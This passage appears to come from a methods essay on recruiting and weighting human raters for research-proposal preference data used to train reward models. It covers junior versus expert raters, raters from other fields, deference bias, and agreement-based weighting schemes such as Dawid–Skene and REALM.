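Reading the rewrite first matters because someone who has just read the original will fill the gaps from memory. At five minutes each, checking TASTE's 135 proposals would take about 11 hours, compared with the roughly 90 hours its raters spent. *TIGER* makes no such check and lists testing whether rewriting preserves the content as further work.

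The developer should also record which proposals the second reader dropped or had to repair. If most of them are unusual, the template or the rewriter is filtering ideas as well as evening out the prose. A developer who keeps the original texts can have other raters score those proposals unedited to see whether the format put them at a disadvantage.

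## Junior researchers as raters

Besides hiding names and evening out the prose, a developer can choose who the raters are. Experienced researchers are scarce and busy, and TASTE needed roughly an hour of their time per pair. Doctoral students and postdocs are more numerous and cost less.

Supporters of junior raters also expect them to be less attached to the dominant view. A professor who has built a career on one theory has something to lose if a rival theory succeeds, and after twenty years of reading the evidence through her own theory, she may sincerely find the rival implausible. A second-year student has published little and has no reputation to protect. If juniors judge about as well as seniors, recruiting them would reduce cost and consensus bias.

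Who counts as junior depends on the field. The experienced raters in TASTE had six months to four years of experience, which would make most of them junior in economics or physics.

### Editors against doctoral students

For *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou gave the same task to both groups. A language model turned 120 recent management articles into research pitches of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the authors, the journal, the methods and the results. (Some detail about methods got through. A sample pitch, on whether listing video gaming on a résumé hurts a job applicant, still describes the experiment's design.)

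Management experts on the team sorted 19 journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", and the test used 30 pitches from each tier. Raters placed each pitch in one of four quality levels, and a rating counted as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that had published the pitch's article. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| | Editors and editorial board members | Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers |
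|---|---|---|
| Raters | 48 | 174 |
| Ratings per pitch | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Average individual accuracy | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 41.6% | 40.8% |
| Same, with panels of the editors' size | 41.6% | 36.1% |

The editors' individual lead of 4.5 points is about 1.7 standard errors if every rating is independent. The editors probably have a small advantage, but these data don't establish one.

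Gong, Li and Zhou describe junior and expert panels of equal size as indistinguishable. They drew 5,000 random sets of junior ratings at the experts' panel size, and those panels averaged 36.1%, 5.5 points below the experts. The expert vote produced a clear winner for only 89 of the 120 pitches, so one standard error is about 5 points, and the test is too small to distinguish a modest expert advantage from none. Taken at face value, the figures mean that juniors needed 21 ratings per pitch to match the editors' three.

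Collecting 21 junior ratings may still be better value than using editors. The juniors received 100 yuan (about 14 US dollars), access to a research tool, or both, for an average of 14.5 ratings each, so the cash payment works out to about a dollar per rating. The team recruited editors through personal contacts and could find only 48.

The juniors also seem to have worked harder, spending about three minutes on each pitch while the editors spent about two. The researchers had already dropped juniors who averaged less than a minute per pitch, whose ratings were right 25.3% of the time, the same as guessing. A developer who hires many juniors can expect some to click through without reading carefully, and timing them is an easy way to catch the worst cases.

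Within the expert panel, career stage, familiarity with the topic and confidence did not predict accuracy. The correlation between familiarity and a correct rating was 0.01. Experts rarely chose the same level as each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.05, and the juniors' was 0.03. The experts' agreement rose to 0.31 on a measure that credits near misses. They seem to have roughly agreed on which pitches were better but set the boundaries between levels differently. Pairs formed from one rater's scores keep that rough ordering and discard the boundaries.

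### What the journal tiers measure

This test used the journal's position in a prestige ranking as the right answer. Suppose that, when two pitches come from journals of different tiers, the pitch from the higher tier is the better idea 70% of the time. A rater with perfect judgment of merit would then score 70%. A rater who cannot judge merit but has learned which topics the top journals like might score 80%, and the test would rank that rater higher.

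Juniors and editors may have nearly tied because they judge ideas about equally well, or because doctoral training taught the juniors the same hierarchy that the editors help to run. The rubric also favored this hierarchy, because it described the highest level partly as work for the most prestigious journals. Neither explanation implies that juniors are free of prestige bias.

The labels also reflect information that no rater had. Editors saw an article's data and results before accepting it, so a dull question with an excellent dataset could reach the top tier. That limits how accurately anyone could predict the labels from the pitch alone.

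Gong, Li and Zhou then trained language models on 4,479 other management pitches, each paired with its journal's tier. Four such models reached 55.0% to 59.2% accuracy on the 120 test pitches. The best, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, beat the editors' majority vote by 17.6 percentage points. Eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1%. The team repeated the training in seven other social sciences, where the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

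They conclude that models can learn a field's taste from its publication records. But the comparison with the human raters was uneven, because the models had trained on thousands of labeled examples and the raters had seen none.

To check whether the models relied on superficial features, the team shortened each pitch to 40 to 60 words, which removed much of the theory and the claims about contribution. GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model either had learned how authors frame papers for top journals or could not handle an unfamiliar format.

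GPT-4.1's result is good evidence that it learned to judge more than polished writing. But a short statement still reveals the topic, and the topic may reveal the journal. When the researchers tried a prompt that named journals, untrained models matched pitches to venues by style and topic instead of evaluating the idea, so the researchers left that prompt out of the main comparison. Training on journal tiers could teach the same matching without naming a journal. The management-trained GPT-4.1 averaged only 37.9% in the seven other fields, which is consistent with its having mostly learned one field's journal hierarchy, though standards of quality may also differ between fields.

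The researchers acknowledge that journal tiers are a proxy for merit and that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant paradigms. A developer could not use journal-tier labels to choose between junior and senior raters, because the higher-scoring group might only know the journal rankings better.

### When an experiment supplies the answer

Forecasts of experimental results avoid this problem because the outcome doesn't depend on journals' judgments. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and nonexperts to predict how people would perform a task under 15 treatments, including different pay rates and psychological motivators. Among the experts, accuracy was not correlated with academic rank, citations, field, or experience with the setting.

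Experts as a group made better forecasts than nonexperts, who included students, but they were no better at putting the treatments in the right order. Choosing between two proposals is also a judgment about order, so this result bears most directly on preference data.

The average expert forecast beat 96% of individual forecasts. This supports the argument for using many junior raters, since a developer can afford to average the judgments of far more juniors than professors.

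A much larger collection of forecasts gives similar results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, and expertise in the field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate, the opposite of what DellaVigna and Pope found in their experiment. A developer should therefore be wary of filtering solo ratings by confidence.

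Forecasters also overestimated the effects of treatments on average. If juniors share that optimism, recruiting more of them won't correct it.

Other evidence favours expertise. In forecasting tournaments on social trends, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, found that scientists were more accurate when they had expertise in the domain they were forecasting. Junior researchers can have such expertise, since a fourth-year student may know the data on her own narrow topic better than her supervisor does. But the finding is a reason not to give proposals to whichever students happen to be available.

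Forecasting is also only part of a rater's job, which is to judge both whether a project would work and whether the answer would be worth having. These studies tested only the first judgment. Experience could still help with the second, which nobody can score by running the experiment.

### Training novice reviewers

Anyone who recruits juniors has to find the good ones and show them what to do. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, tried this at the ICML 2020 conference:

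1. They invited master's and junior PhD students, mostly from five leading US universities, to review one paper each as an audition. Of the 187 who received a paper, 134 handed in a review.
2. The researchers removed the numerical scores and judged the written reviews, with help from the papers' own authors and an outside expert. They invited the 52 strongest reviewers to join the conference. Only 12% of these had the publications and reviewing experience that ICML required of people who put themselves forward.
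3. Each novice reviewed three papers and could put questions to a senior researcher. The organizers sent examples and reminders, and asked for corrections when reviews had common faults. Many first drafts discussed the authors instead of the paper.

Mentoring all 52 novices took about half the effort of one meta-reviewer, a senior person who oversees about 20 submissions. Meta-reviewers then rated the reviews from 1 (failed to meet expectations) to 3 (exceeded them) without knowing which reviewers were novices. The novices' reviews averaged 2.26 and the regular reviewers' averaged 2.08.

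This study compares the best two fifths of the novices who auditioned with the regular reviewers. The novices also reviewed fewer papers than the regular reviewers, who averaged 5.4, and the novices' papers matched their expertise more closely. Their reviews were two thirds longer, and Stelmakh and colleagues warn that meta-reviewers may have mistaken length for quality. First-time reviewers may also try harder.

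A second comparison from the same conference suggests that selection and mentoring mattered. About a third of the regular reviewers had nominated themselves, and most of them were early in their careers. They had no audition or mentor, and they averaged 2.02, compared with 2.11 for the more senior reviewers the organizers had invited.

The experiment has a larger limitation for preference data, because the meta-reviewers rated the written reviews, while a reward model learns from the scores. A novice can write a careful, useful review and still rank the wrong paper higher. The novices' scores show only that they were not unusually harsh, averaging 3.34 out of 6 against 3.25 from the regular reviewers, a difference that could easily be chance. A trial for choosing preference raters should test their choices as well as their comments, for example on pairs where many earlier raters agreed or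 where results have since come in.

Stelmakh and colleagues don't think novices can replace experienced reviewers. They suggest that juniors check technical details, such as proofs, while seniors judge the broader picture and likely impact.

### Deference to earlier verdicts

Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) ran a concealed second experiment during the auditions, which they describe in *Prior and Prejudice*. They randomly assigned the novices to see one of two checklists on the first page of the paper they reviewed. One mentioned only that the authors had submitted their code. The other added that NeurIPS had rejected an earlier version. The rest of the paper was identical. The analysis covers 133 reviewers and 19 papers.

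Novices who saw the rejection notice scored the paper 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). On the separate five-point scales, the notice lowered quality scores the most, by 0.46, and originality scores the least, by 0.21, a drop that could be due to chance.

The researchers compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, one written with the rejection notice and one without. The review written with the notice gave the higher score only 42% of the time, counting ties as half. A prestige bonus of 0.3, the figure in the earlier examples, gives a favoured proposal about a 57% chance of winning, so the notice hurt a paper about as much as that bonus helps a proposal. The 42% estimate is rough, with an interval from 32% to 52%.

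These students had no stake in NeurIPS's decision and little reputation to defend, yet they gave lower scores to a paper that a more senior group had apparently rejected. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including that the novices deferred to reviewers they assumed were more experienced. The audition may have added to the effect, since agreeing with a past rejection is a safe way to look discerning.

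The experiment had no senior group, so it can't show that juniors defer more than professors. Professors also defer. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an experiment, similar to the one by Lane and colleagues, in which 47% of medical school faculty changed their own score after seeing invented scores, nearly always toward the invented ones.

The notice had no measurable effect on the novices' confidence, so a confidence filter like TASTE's would keep the affected ratings. Hiding a proposal's history along with its authors is safer. This means removing any sign that a funder rejected it, a workshop accepted it, or earlier raters liked it. Juniors who discuss proposals with seniors should do so anonymously, for the same reason.

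### Numbers and shared errors

How much does a developer gain by replacing a few experts with many juniors? Suppose a junior's rating has twice as much noise as an expert's, and experts score proposals from famous laboratories 0.3 too high. The juniors may share that bias in full, or have only half of it:

| Panel | Noise in the average | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 experts | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
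| 21 juniors, same bias | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 21 juniors, half the bias | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 210 juniors, same bias | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 210 juniors, half the bias | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

With 21 juniors, most of the improvement comes from the number of raters. With 210, the noise is nearly gone, and the error depends mainly on whether juniors are less biased than experts. A reward model that learns from thousands of ratings is closer to the case with 210 juniors. Cheap labels are therefore a good reason to recruit juniors for a small test set, but for a large training set the argument for recruiting them depends on their independence.

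Junior researchers may not be so independent. Doctoral students learn what a good proposal looks like from their supervisors and from the papers their field rewards. They choose thesis topics partly with jobs in mind, so they may follow fashion more closely than a tenured professor, who can ignore it at less risk. Nearly all of the 52 novices at ICML came from five leading universities, and a dataset built from such a group could reflect those departments' preferences even though none of its raters is famous. Recruiting from many universities, and limiting how many raters share a supervisor, would make their errors less alike.

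The main reason to expect less consensus bias from juniors is that they may be kinder than seniors to ideas that challenge the prevailing view, but none of these experiments measured whether they are. The division of labour that Stelmakh and colleagues propose would also give up much of that benefit, because a senior researcher's stake in the current theory is likely to matter most in judgments of impact. Before paying for a full dataset, a developer can test for the benefit by giving students and established researchers the same unorthodox and conventional proposals, without names or history. If the students don't rate the unorthodox proposals higher, relative to the conventional ones, than the established researchers do, juniors are still cheaper and more numerous, but there is little reason to expect them to reduce consensus bias.

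## Raters from other fields

A developer who doubts that students think independently of their supervisors can recruit raters from other fields. A heart disease researcher's career doesn't depend on which theory of neurotoxicity wins. But she also knows less about neurotoxicity, so she may not realise that a proposed test is unreliable or that another group has already run the experiment. It is hard to find raters who know a topic well but have no stake in it.

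Intellectual distance is the gap between a rater's research and the item she is rating, usually measured by how much their topics or text overlap. The main studies disagree about whether closeness raises or lowers scores.

### Close raters who scored lower

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, report an experiment on peer review that they ran in a competition for seed grants at a US medical school. Seed grants pay for the early work behind a larger application. An open call for ideas about endocrine disease brought in 150 single-author proposals of about six pages each.

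The researchers recruited 142 scientists from the school. About a third had published on endocrine disease, a third had only a co-author who had, and a third had no connection to the field. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their impact on patients, care or research, without knowing who had written them or how anyone else had scored them. That produced 2,130 scores, about 14 per proposal. The researchers measured distance in three steps:

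1. A librarian described each proposal with keywords from Medical Subject Headings, the vocabulary of 26,579 terms that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers.
2. The researchers counted how often each term appeared on a rater's own publications.
3. They calculated the overlap between the two lists and ranked all the rater–proposal pairs from the closest (1%) to the most distant (100%).

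Raters gave higher scores to proposals further from their own expertise. After adjusting for differences between proposals and between raters, the most distant raters scored 0.86 points higher than the closest (standard error 0.33). That gap is about half the 1.7-point standard deviation that remains after the same adjustment. The researchers assigned proposals at random, so close raters can't have scored lower simply because they received worse proposals.

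Boudreau and colleagues think the cause is knowledge, not self-interest. If raters were marking down rivals, the effect should be especially strong for the very closest proposals, but it was linear across the whole range. It also didn't depend on seniority, and nearly every rater showed it. Anyone can easily see a proposal's promised benefits, while many of its flaws are visible only to a specialist. Krisch, in *Tough Crowd*, reports a similar pattern from a study by Stephen Gallo and colleagues, in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

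Forming pairs from one rater's scores doesn't remove this effect, because the same rater can be close to one proposal and far from the other. If two proposals are equally good and lie at opposite ends of the distance range, the more distant one would win about 64% of the time. For two proposals picked at random, the more distant one would win about 55% of the time. If most raters come from the dominant topic, the effect would count against that topic, the opposite of consensus bias.

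A more dramatic result deserves less weight. When the researchers ranked the proposals by their closest raters' scores instead of the average of all raters, proposals moved by 31.8 places on average, compared with about 50 for two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals. But noise could explain nearly all of the shift if each proposal's score came from a single closest rater. Differences between proposals account for only 26% of the variation in scores, which implies that a ranking based on any one of each proposal's 14 raters, near or far, would differ from the group's by about 32 places.

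The researchers also adjusted the close raters' scores to remove leniency and the effect of distance. The adjusted ranking differed more from the group's, but only among the better proposals. The researchers take this as a sign that specialists notice subtle differences between strong proposals. The test is indirect, because nobody knows which proposals were the best.

Using raters from other fields did not prevent unusual proposals from scoring lower. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together on an indexed paper. The most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for topic, format and the author's record. Nearly all the drop came from the most novel fifth, and among the rest a little more novelty raised scores.

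The novelty penalty did not change detectably with raters' distance, but the estimate is imprecise. The most distant raters could have been anywhere from 1.7 points kinder to novelty than the closest raters to 2.5 points harsher.

The evidence for the novelty penalty is also weak. It comes from roughly 50 proposals, and the simple correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, so almost all of the penalty appears only after the statistical adjustments. The researchers can't rule out that the most novel proposals really were less promising.

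### Close reviewers who favoured their own area

The NIH funds applications on the advice of committees that know who applied and discuss the proposals together. In a guide for applicants, one reviewer admitted to thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". Li (2013) quotes this remark in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* and tests whether such favouritism outweighs the benefit of specialists' knowledge.

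Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Applicants with many related reviewers may be better scientists, so she compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members with similar qualifications.

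Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for large NIH grants have often done much of the research already and publish it whether or not they win. She matched applications to papers by the same applicant that appeared too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and used those papers' citations to measure quality.

Favouritism and expertise affect funding in different ways. Favouritism raises the chances of every related application, good or bad. Expertise helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones, because a specialist can tell them apart. On a graph of funding against quality, favouritism lifts the line and expertise makes it steeper. Li found both:

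- Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would.
- The link between quality and funding was over 50% stronger for applicants with at least one related permanent member.
- If committees had treated these applicants as unrelated, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%.

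A biased specialist can therefore still give useful advice. Suppose, in Li's model, that the committee should fund anything with an expected quality above 6, and a reviewer favors her own area by one point. She will recommend anything in that area that she expects to exceed 5. Most of what she recommends may still be well above 6, so the committee does better to follow her advice. If her bias is so strong that she recommends nearly everything, her advice is worthless.

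The gain is small, and in the published version Li concludes only that expertise "weakly" outweighs bias (*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li, 2017). Her measure of quality also favours the specialists. Reviewers who cite an applicant belong to the community whose citations the study uses to measure quality, so some of their apparent insight may be knowledge of what that community will cite. They also know the applicant's earlier work, which a blinded rater couldn't draw on without knowing who the applicant was.

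Blinding may explain much of the contrast with the seed-grant competition. Boudreau and colleagues note that NIH reviewers know who applied and decide after open discussion, whereas their own raters worked alone and blind. The prospect of funding matters too. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) gives two reasons for favouritism at the NIH: scientists like their own fields, and they may benefit when similar research wins funding. Someone who rates anonymous proposals for a dataset still likes her own field but has little to gain from favouring it.

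For training a reward model, raters' missing expertise is a bigger problem than their consistent bias, because a developer can estimate how much raters favour or punish proposals close to their own field and subtract it, but can't correct for flaws that raters from distant fields never noticed.

### Judging an idea and wanting to pursue it

Bao and colleagues surveyed scientists about AI-written hypotheses that came from the scientists' own papers, so these raters were about as close to the ideas as a rater can be. In all, 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 complete sets of ratings on nine-point scales.

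The researchers measured how closely each hypothesis resembled the scientist's own, on a scale where 1 means a match in meaning. If one hypothesis scored 0.1 higher on this scale than another, the same scientist would typically rate it:

- 0.34 points more likely to be true
- 0.23 points more feasible
- 0.32 points less novel
- 0.13 points more attractive to pursue, beyond what the other three ratings would predict

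Counting the indirect effect through the other ratings, the closer hypothesis gains about 0.23 points of willingness to pursue it.

Some of this probably reflects what the scientists knew. They had already tested their own hypotheses and presumably found support for many of them, so they had good reason to think a similar one was true. Their lower novelty ratings are also fair. The extra 0.13 looks more like a preference for their own work, though the wording of the survey question could also explain it.

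After rating all five hypotheses, the scientists said how likely they would be to study each one for a new paper. Their answers depend on each hypothesis's merit but also on their own equipment, skills and plans, so a chemist about to retire could think an idea excellent and still answer 1.

The answers also varied with seniority. In a model that controlled for the quality ratings, the most cited scientists were 0.16 points less willing to pursue an idea than the least cited, and the gap was 0.51 points in the social sciences. Senior and junior scientists barely differed, though, in their ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. Some of the reluctance may be dislike of AI, since the survey told everyone that an AI had written the hypotheses. This reluctance entered the data through the question about pursuing an idea, not the questions about whether it was sound or new.

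Separate questions also let a developer decide how much each quality counts. The scientists' heavier weighting of probability came to 0.31 for each point, against 0.12 for a point of novelty. Take two hypotheses that are equally feasible:

| | Novelty | Probability | Total with the scientists' weights | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual hypothesis | 8 | 4 | 2.20 | 12 |
| Familiar hypothesis | 4 | 6 | 2.34 | 10 |

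A reward model trained on willingness to pursue would score the familiar hypothesis higher, and nobody could later separate the raters' preference for safety from their judgment of merit. With separate scores, the developer can choose weights that favour the unusual hypothesis.

This loses the rater's overall verdict, which is the closest thing in the data to research taste. A developer can keep some of it by holding the team constant and asking whether a competent group should pursue the idea, although a rater may still imagine a group much like her own.

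The definitions given to raters need as much care as the questions. Bao and colleagues told raters that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive". Most raters find an idea intuitive when it fits what they already believe, so this wording invites consensus bias. It would be safer to ask raters how likely they think the hypothesis is and what evidence they have in mind.

Bao and colleagues trained their reward model on the three quality ratings and left out willingness to pursue. The model was about as accurate in social science (62% to 67%) as in biology (62% to 69%). Their 61% reference figure comes from conference reviews. They took pairs of papers that one reviewer slot had scored differently and checked how often another slot's scores favored the same paper. Different people fill the same slot on different papers, so differences in leniency lower that figure. Beating it therefore doesn't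 show that the model judges hypotheses better than a scientist would. Almost every hypothesis had only one rater, so the survey data can't be used to estimate how often two scientists would agree, or to learn how a scientist from a distant field would have rated the same hypothesis.

### People with no training in the field

Boudreau and colleagues' distant raters were still accomplished medical researchers. The best evidence on complete outsiders comes from forecasts of whether a published result will hold up when other researchers repeat the study.

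Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a psychology PhD, including online workers and first-year psychology students, whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time. Those who also learned the strength of the original evidence were right 67% of the time. Prediction markets in which experts bet on replications have reached 73%, but on a larger set of findings.

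Outsiders can evidently do better with a short briefing on the evidence, and a developer could supply one with each proposal. But every outsider who reads the briefing will pick up its writer's view of the field.

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) compared beginners with people experienced in judging quantitative social science. Both used the IDEA protocol, the discussion method that TASTE resembles. On the 29 claims with adequate replications, beginners classified 69% correctly and the experienced groups 61%, a difference of two or three claims. Neither beginners nor experienced participants had expertise in all the topics.

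Specialists don't always do well either. Marcoci and colleagues describe a survey in which specialists predicted whether replications of five mouse studies of cancer would find a significant effect. The specialists had written papers similar to the originals and averaged about 90 publications each, but they were right only 30% of the time. None of the five studies replicated, so the specialists were too optimistic about work close to their own.

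In published psychology, a rater will also beat chance at forecasts like these by simply doubting whatever sounds surprising. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* reports Hoogeveen and colleagues' conclusion that "counterintuitive findings are the least likely to be replicated successfully". In a dataset meant to teach research taste, the same habit is consensus bias, because the rater marks down every surprising proposal, including the few that are right.

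A common objection to raters from other fields is that people who can't follow an argument judge something else, such as the author's reputation or the fluency of the prose. *Does peer review choose the best science?* explains why this can be hard to detect. If elite institutions produce more highly cited research, a system that rewards institutional rank without reading any applications can appear to pick promising work. A developer who checks outsiders' choices against citations may therefore mistake deference to reputation for an ability to judge research. Hiding names removes the most obvious cue, and normalizing style reduces the effect of polished prose.

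Neither helps with flaws that only a specialist would notice. If outsiders supply all the labels, the generator can raise its score by promising more, and the labels won't penalise a method that can't work.

### Mixing near and distant raters

A developer can ask specialists whether the method can work and whether anyone has already done the project, and ask people from other fields how much the result would matter if the project succeeded. Specialists are better placed to answer the first two questions, but a neurotoxicologist, for example, is a poor judge of how interesting neurotoxicology is compared with other subjects.

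Raters could also work in stages. Boudreau found that peer review is better at screening proposals than at ranking them, so distant raters, who are easier to find, could remove the weakest proposals and leave specialists to rank the rest. Distant raters tend to be generous, but at this stage a generous mistake takes up only some of a specialist's time. Wrongly rejecting an unusual idea is worse, so the developer should let a proposal through if even one rater strongly supports it.

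Whatever the arrangement, the developer should correct for distance before averaging scores. Boudreau and colleagues recommend this and did it in their own analysis. A simple version adds a distance term to each score:

score(i, j) = merit(j) + leniency(i) + β × distance(i, j) + noise(i, j)

Here distance runs from 0 for the closest pair to 1 for the most distant, and β is the number of points the most distant raters add to the same proposal. Suppose β is 0.86 and two proposals have these averages:

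| Proposal | Average distance of its raters | Average score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded topic | 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.83 |
| Neglected topic | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.61 |

The proposal on the neglected topic led only because its raters knew less about it. In a dataset where raters favour their own area, β would be negative and the correction would help neglected topics instead. A developer therefore has to estimate β from the new ratings instead of reusing the 0.86, which requires assigning proposals to raters at random. If raters choose what to read, or an editor matches them to proposals, specialists may see better or worse work than other raters, and the estimate of β will include that difference in quality.

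For choices between two proposals, the same term goes into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater i prefers A to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) + β × [distance(i, A) − distance(i, B)])

The similar adjustment for style discussed earlier ran into trouble because the reward model could infer style from the text and learn it anyway. Distance, however, depends on the rater as well as the text. If both near and distant raters judge the same proposal, the model can't infer from the text which kind of rater gave a judgment, so β has to account for the difference. This no longer holds if all the raters come from one topic, because the model can then infer distance from the text alone.

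The correction removes only the average lean, and distant raters will still miss flaws. Li's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much more a near rating is worth. If near and distant scores are equally noisy, but near scores follow merit 1.5 times as closely, a near rating should get 1.5 times the weight in the average. One near rating then gives as much information about merit as 2.25 distant ones (1.5 squared). On those assumptions, specialists are better value unless they cost more than 2.25 times as much as distant raters. The 1.5 comes from committees that knew the applicants' names, and quality was measured by citations, so the advantage could be smaller among blinded raters.

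Raters from other fields can also make up for a shortage of specialists. Chemists wrote only 3% of the preprints in Bao and colleagues' sample. A reward model trained only on chemists' ratings predicted their feasibility choices 48% of the time, no better than guessing, while one trained on ratings from all four fields did so 59% of the time. The four-field model was also more accurate on novelty (63% against 60%) and probability (68% against 62%). In biology, which had far more data, the model trained only on biologists' ratings was more accurate on all three criteria.

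## Weighting raters by track record

However a developer recruits raters, some will judge better than others, so the developer may want to give the better ones more weight. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, this takes one line of code, which multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weight of the rater who made it. A choice from a rater with weight 2 then counts as much as two identical choices from a rater with weight 1.

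Deciding what the weight should depend on is harder. "Track record" can mean a rater's standing (citations and posts held), how often the rater agrees with other raters, or how often the rater's past forecasts were right. These measures can rank the same people in opposite orders.

### Standing

Weighting raters by their standing in the field, such as by citation count, undoes much of what authorship blinding achieves. Blinding stops a famous author's name from raising a proposal's ratings, but citation weights give famous raters more influence over which proposals win, and raters tend to prefer ideas that resemble their own work. Citation weights would also let a few people dominate the data. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, recruited 25 researchers whose citation counts averaged 1,274 and ranged from 14 to 14,378. Weighting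 by citations would give the most-cited researcher 45% of the vote.

Weighting raters by standing might be acceptable if standing predicted accuracy, but academic rank and citations did not predict it among the forecasters that DellaVigna and Pope studied. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, mentions a comparison in which citation weights did about as well as equal weights, and a few studies in which experts' rankings of one another ran counter to actual performance. This evidence is second-hand, but it gives no reason to prefer weighting by standing to equal weights.

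### Agreement with other raters

Agreement-based weighting needs no outside information, which makes it the easiest method to apply. The classic version comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene (1979). In its simplest form, for choices between two items, each rater has one unknown accuracy, a, and the method works like this:

1. For each pair, take the majority's choice as a provisional answer.
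2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of provisional answers he or she matches.
3. Give each rater the weight log(a / (1 − a)), the log-odds of being right.
4. For each pair, add up the weights of the raters who chose A and subtract the weights of those who chose B. The logistic function turns the result into a probability that A is better.
5. Estimate the accuracies again from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

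If raters err independently, a vote from a rater with accuracy a multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen item by a / (1 − a). The logarithms of these factors add, so each rater's weight is ln(a / (1 − a)). A rater with 50% accuracy gets a weight of 0, one with 60% gets 0.41, and one with 90% gets 2.20. One 90% rater therefore outvotes five 60% raters, whose weights total 2.03.

The assumption of independent errors fails when raters share a bias. Suppose five raters judge 100 pairs. On 60 pairs, all five choose the better item. On the other 40, the more prestigious item is worse, but three raters choose it.

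| | Three raters drawn to prestige | Other two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that match the majority | 100% | 60% |
| Choices that are correct | 60% | 100% |
| Weight based on agreement | 4.60 | 0.41 |
| Weight based on true accuracy | 0.41 | 4.60 |

(The weights treat 100% as 99%, since the log-odds of certainty are infinite.)

Agreement weights reverse the real order of the raters. On each of the 40 disputed pairs, the prestigious item gets a total weight of 13.8 and the other item gets 0.8, so the result is near certainty where a simple vote would have shown a 3–2 split. Repeating the steps doesn't help. The wrong solution even fits the data better than the right one, because it assumes two unreliable raters instead of three.

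By checking how often raters dissent together, a developer can see from the records that the raters form two camps, though not which camp is right. If the two dissenters were independent raters with 60% accuracy, they would both be wrong on about 16 pairs, but they both disagree with the majority on 40.

Researchers can err together in this way. Wen and colleagues gave 45 pairs of language-processing ideas with known experimental results to specialists, five for each topic. The specialists matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time, while five people answering by coin toss would match theirs 69% of the time. If the specialists' errors had been independent, 75% agreement would imply that each was right about 70% of the time and the majority about 84% of the time. The majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs. The specialists apparently shared an idea of what a promising method looks like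 that didn't predict which method worked. Wen and colleagues found that mathematical complexity often misled the specialists. Specialists may do better on ordinary pairs, since Wen and colleagues picked these to be challenging.

### Learning trust during training

Newer methods estimate each rater's reliability while they train the model. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess. For a choice between two items the formula is

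P(rater i chooses A) = β(i) × P(model chooses A) + (1 − β(i)) / 2

where β(i) is the rater's trust, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model and the trust values together, so raters whose labels the model can't predict lose influence. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, REALM works when each item has only one label. That is the usual situation in research preference data, as in the survey by Bao and colleagues.

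Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on real labels from crowd workers who judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With every label kept, a mid-sized model reached 93.5% accuracy with REALM, 91.6% with Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% with majority voting. However, the pool contained only the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct answers and the 150 who agreed least. On a dataset with trained raters of similar quality, REALM made no real difference, and a panel of recruited researchers is probably closer to that case. Trust is also hard to estimate when raters have only two options, as when choosing between two proposals. In one simulation with two options, REALM gave a rater who was right 90% of the time a trust of only 0.28.

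REALM would reproduce the mistake in the five-rater example if the text showed which item looked prestigious. The model would learn the majority's rule and assign a trust near 1 to the three raters in the majority and about 0.2 to the two accurate raters.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further and allow trust to be negative. They multiply the gap between two items' scores by the rater's trust, α:

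P(rater i prefers A to B) = logistic(α(i) × [r(A) − r(B)])

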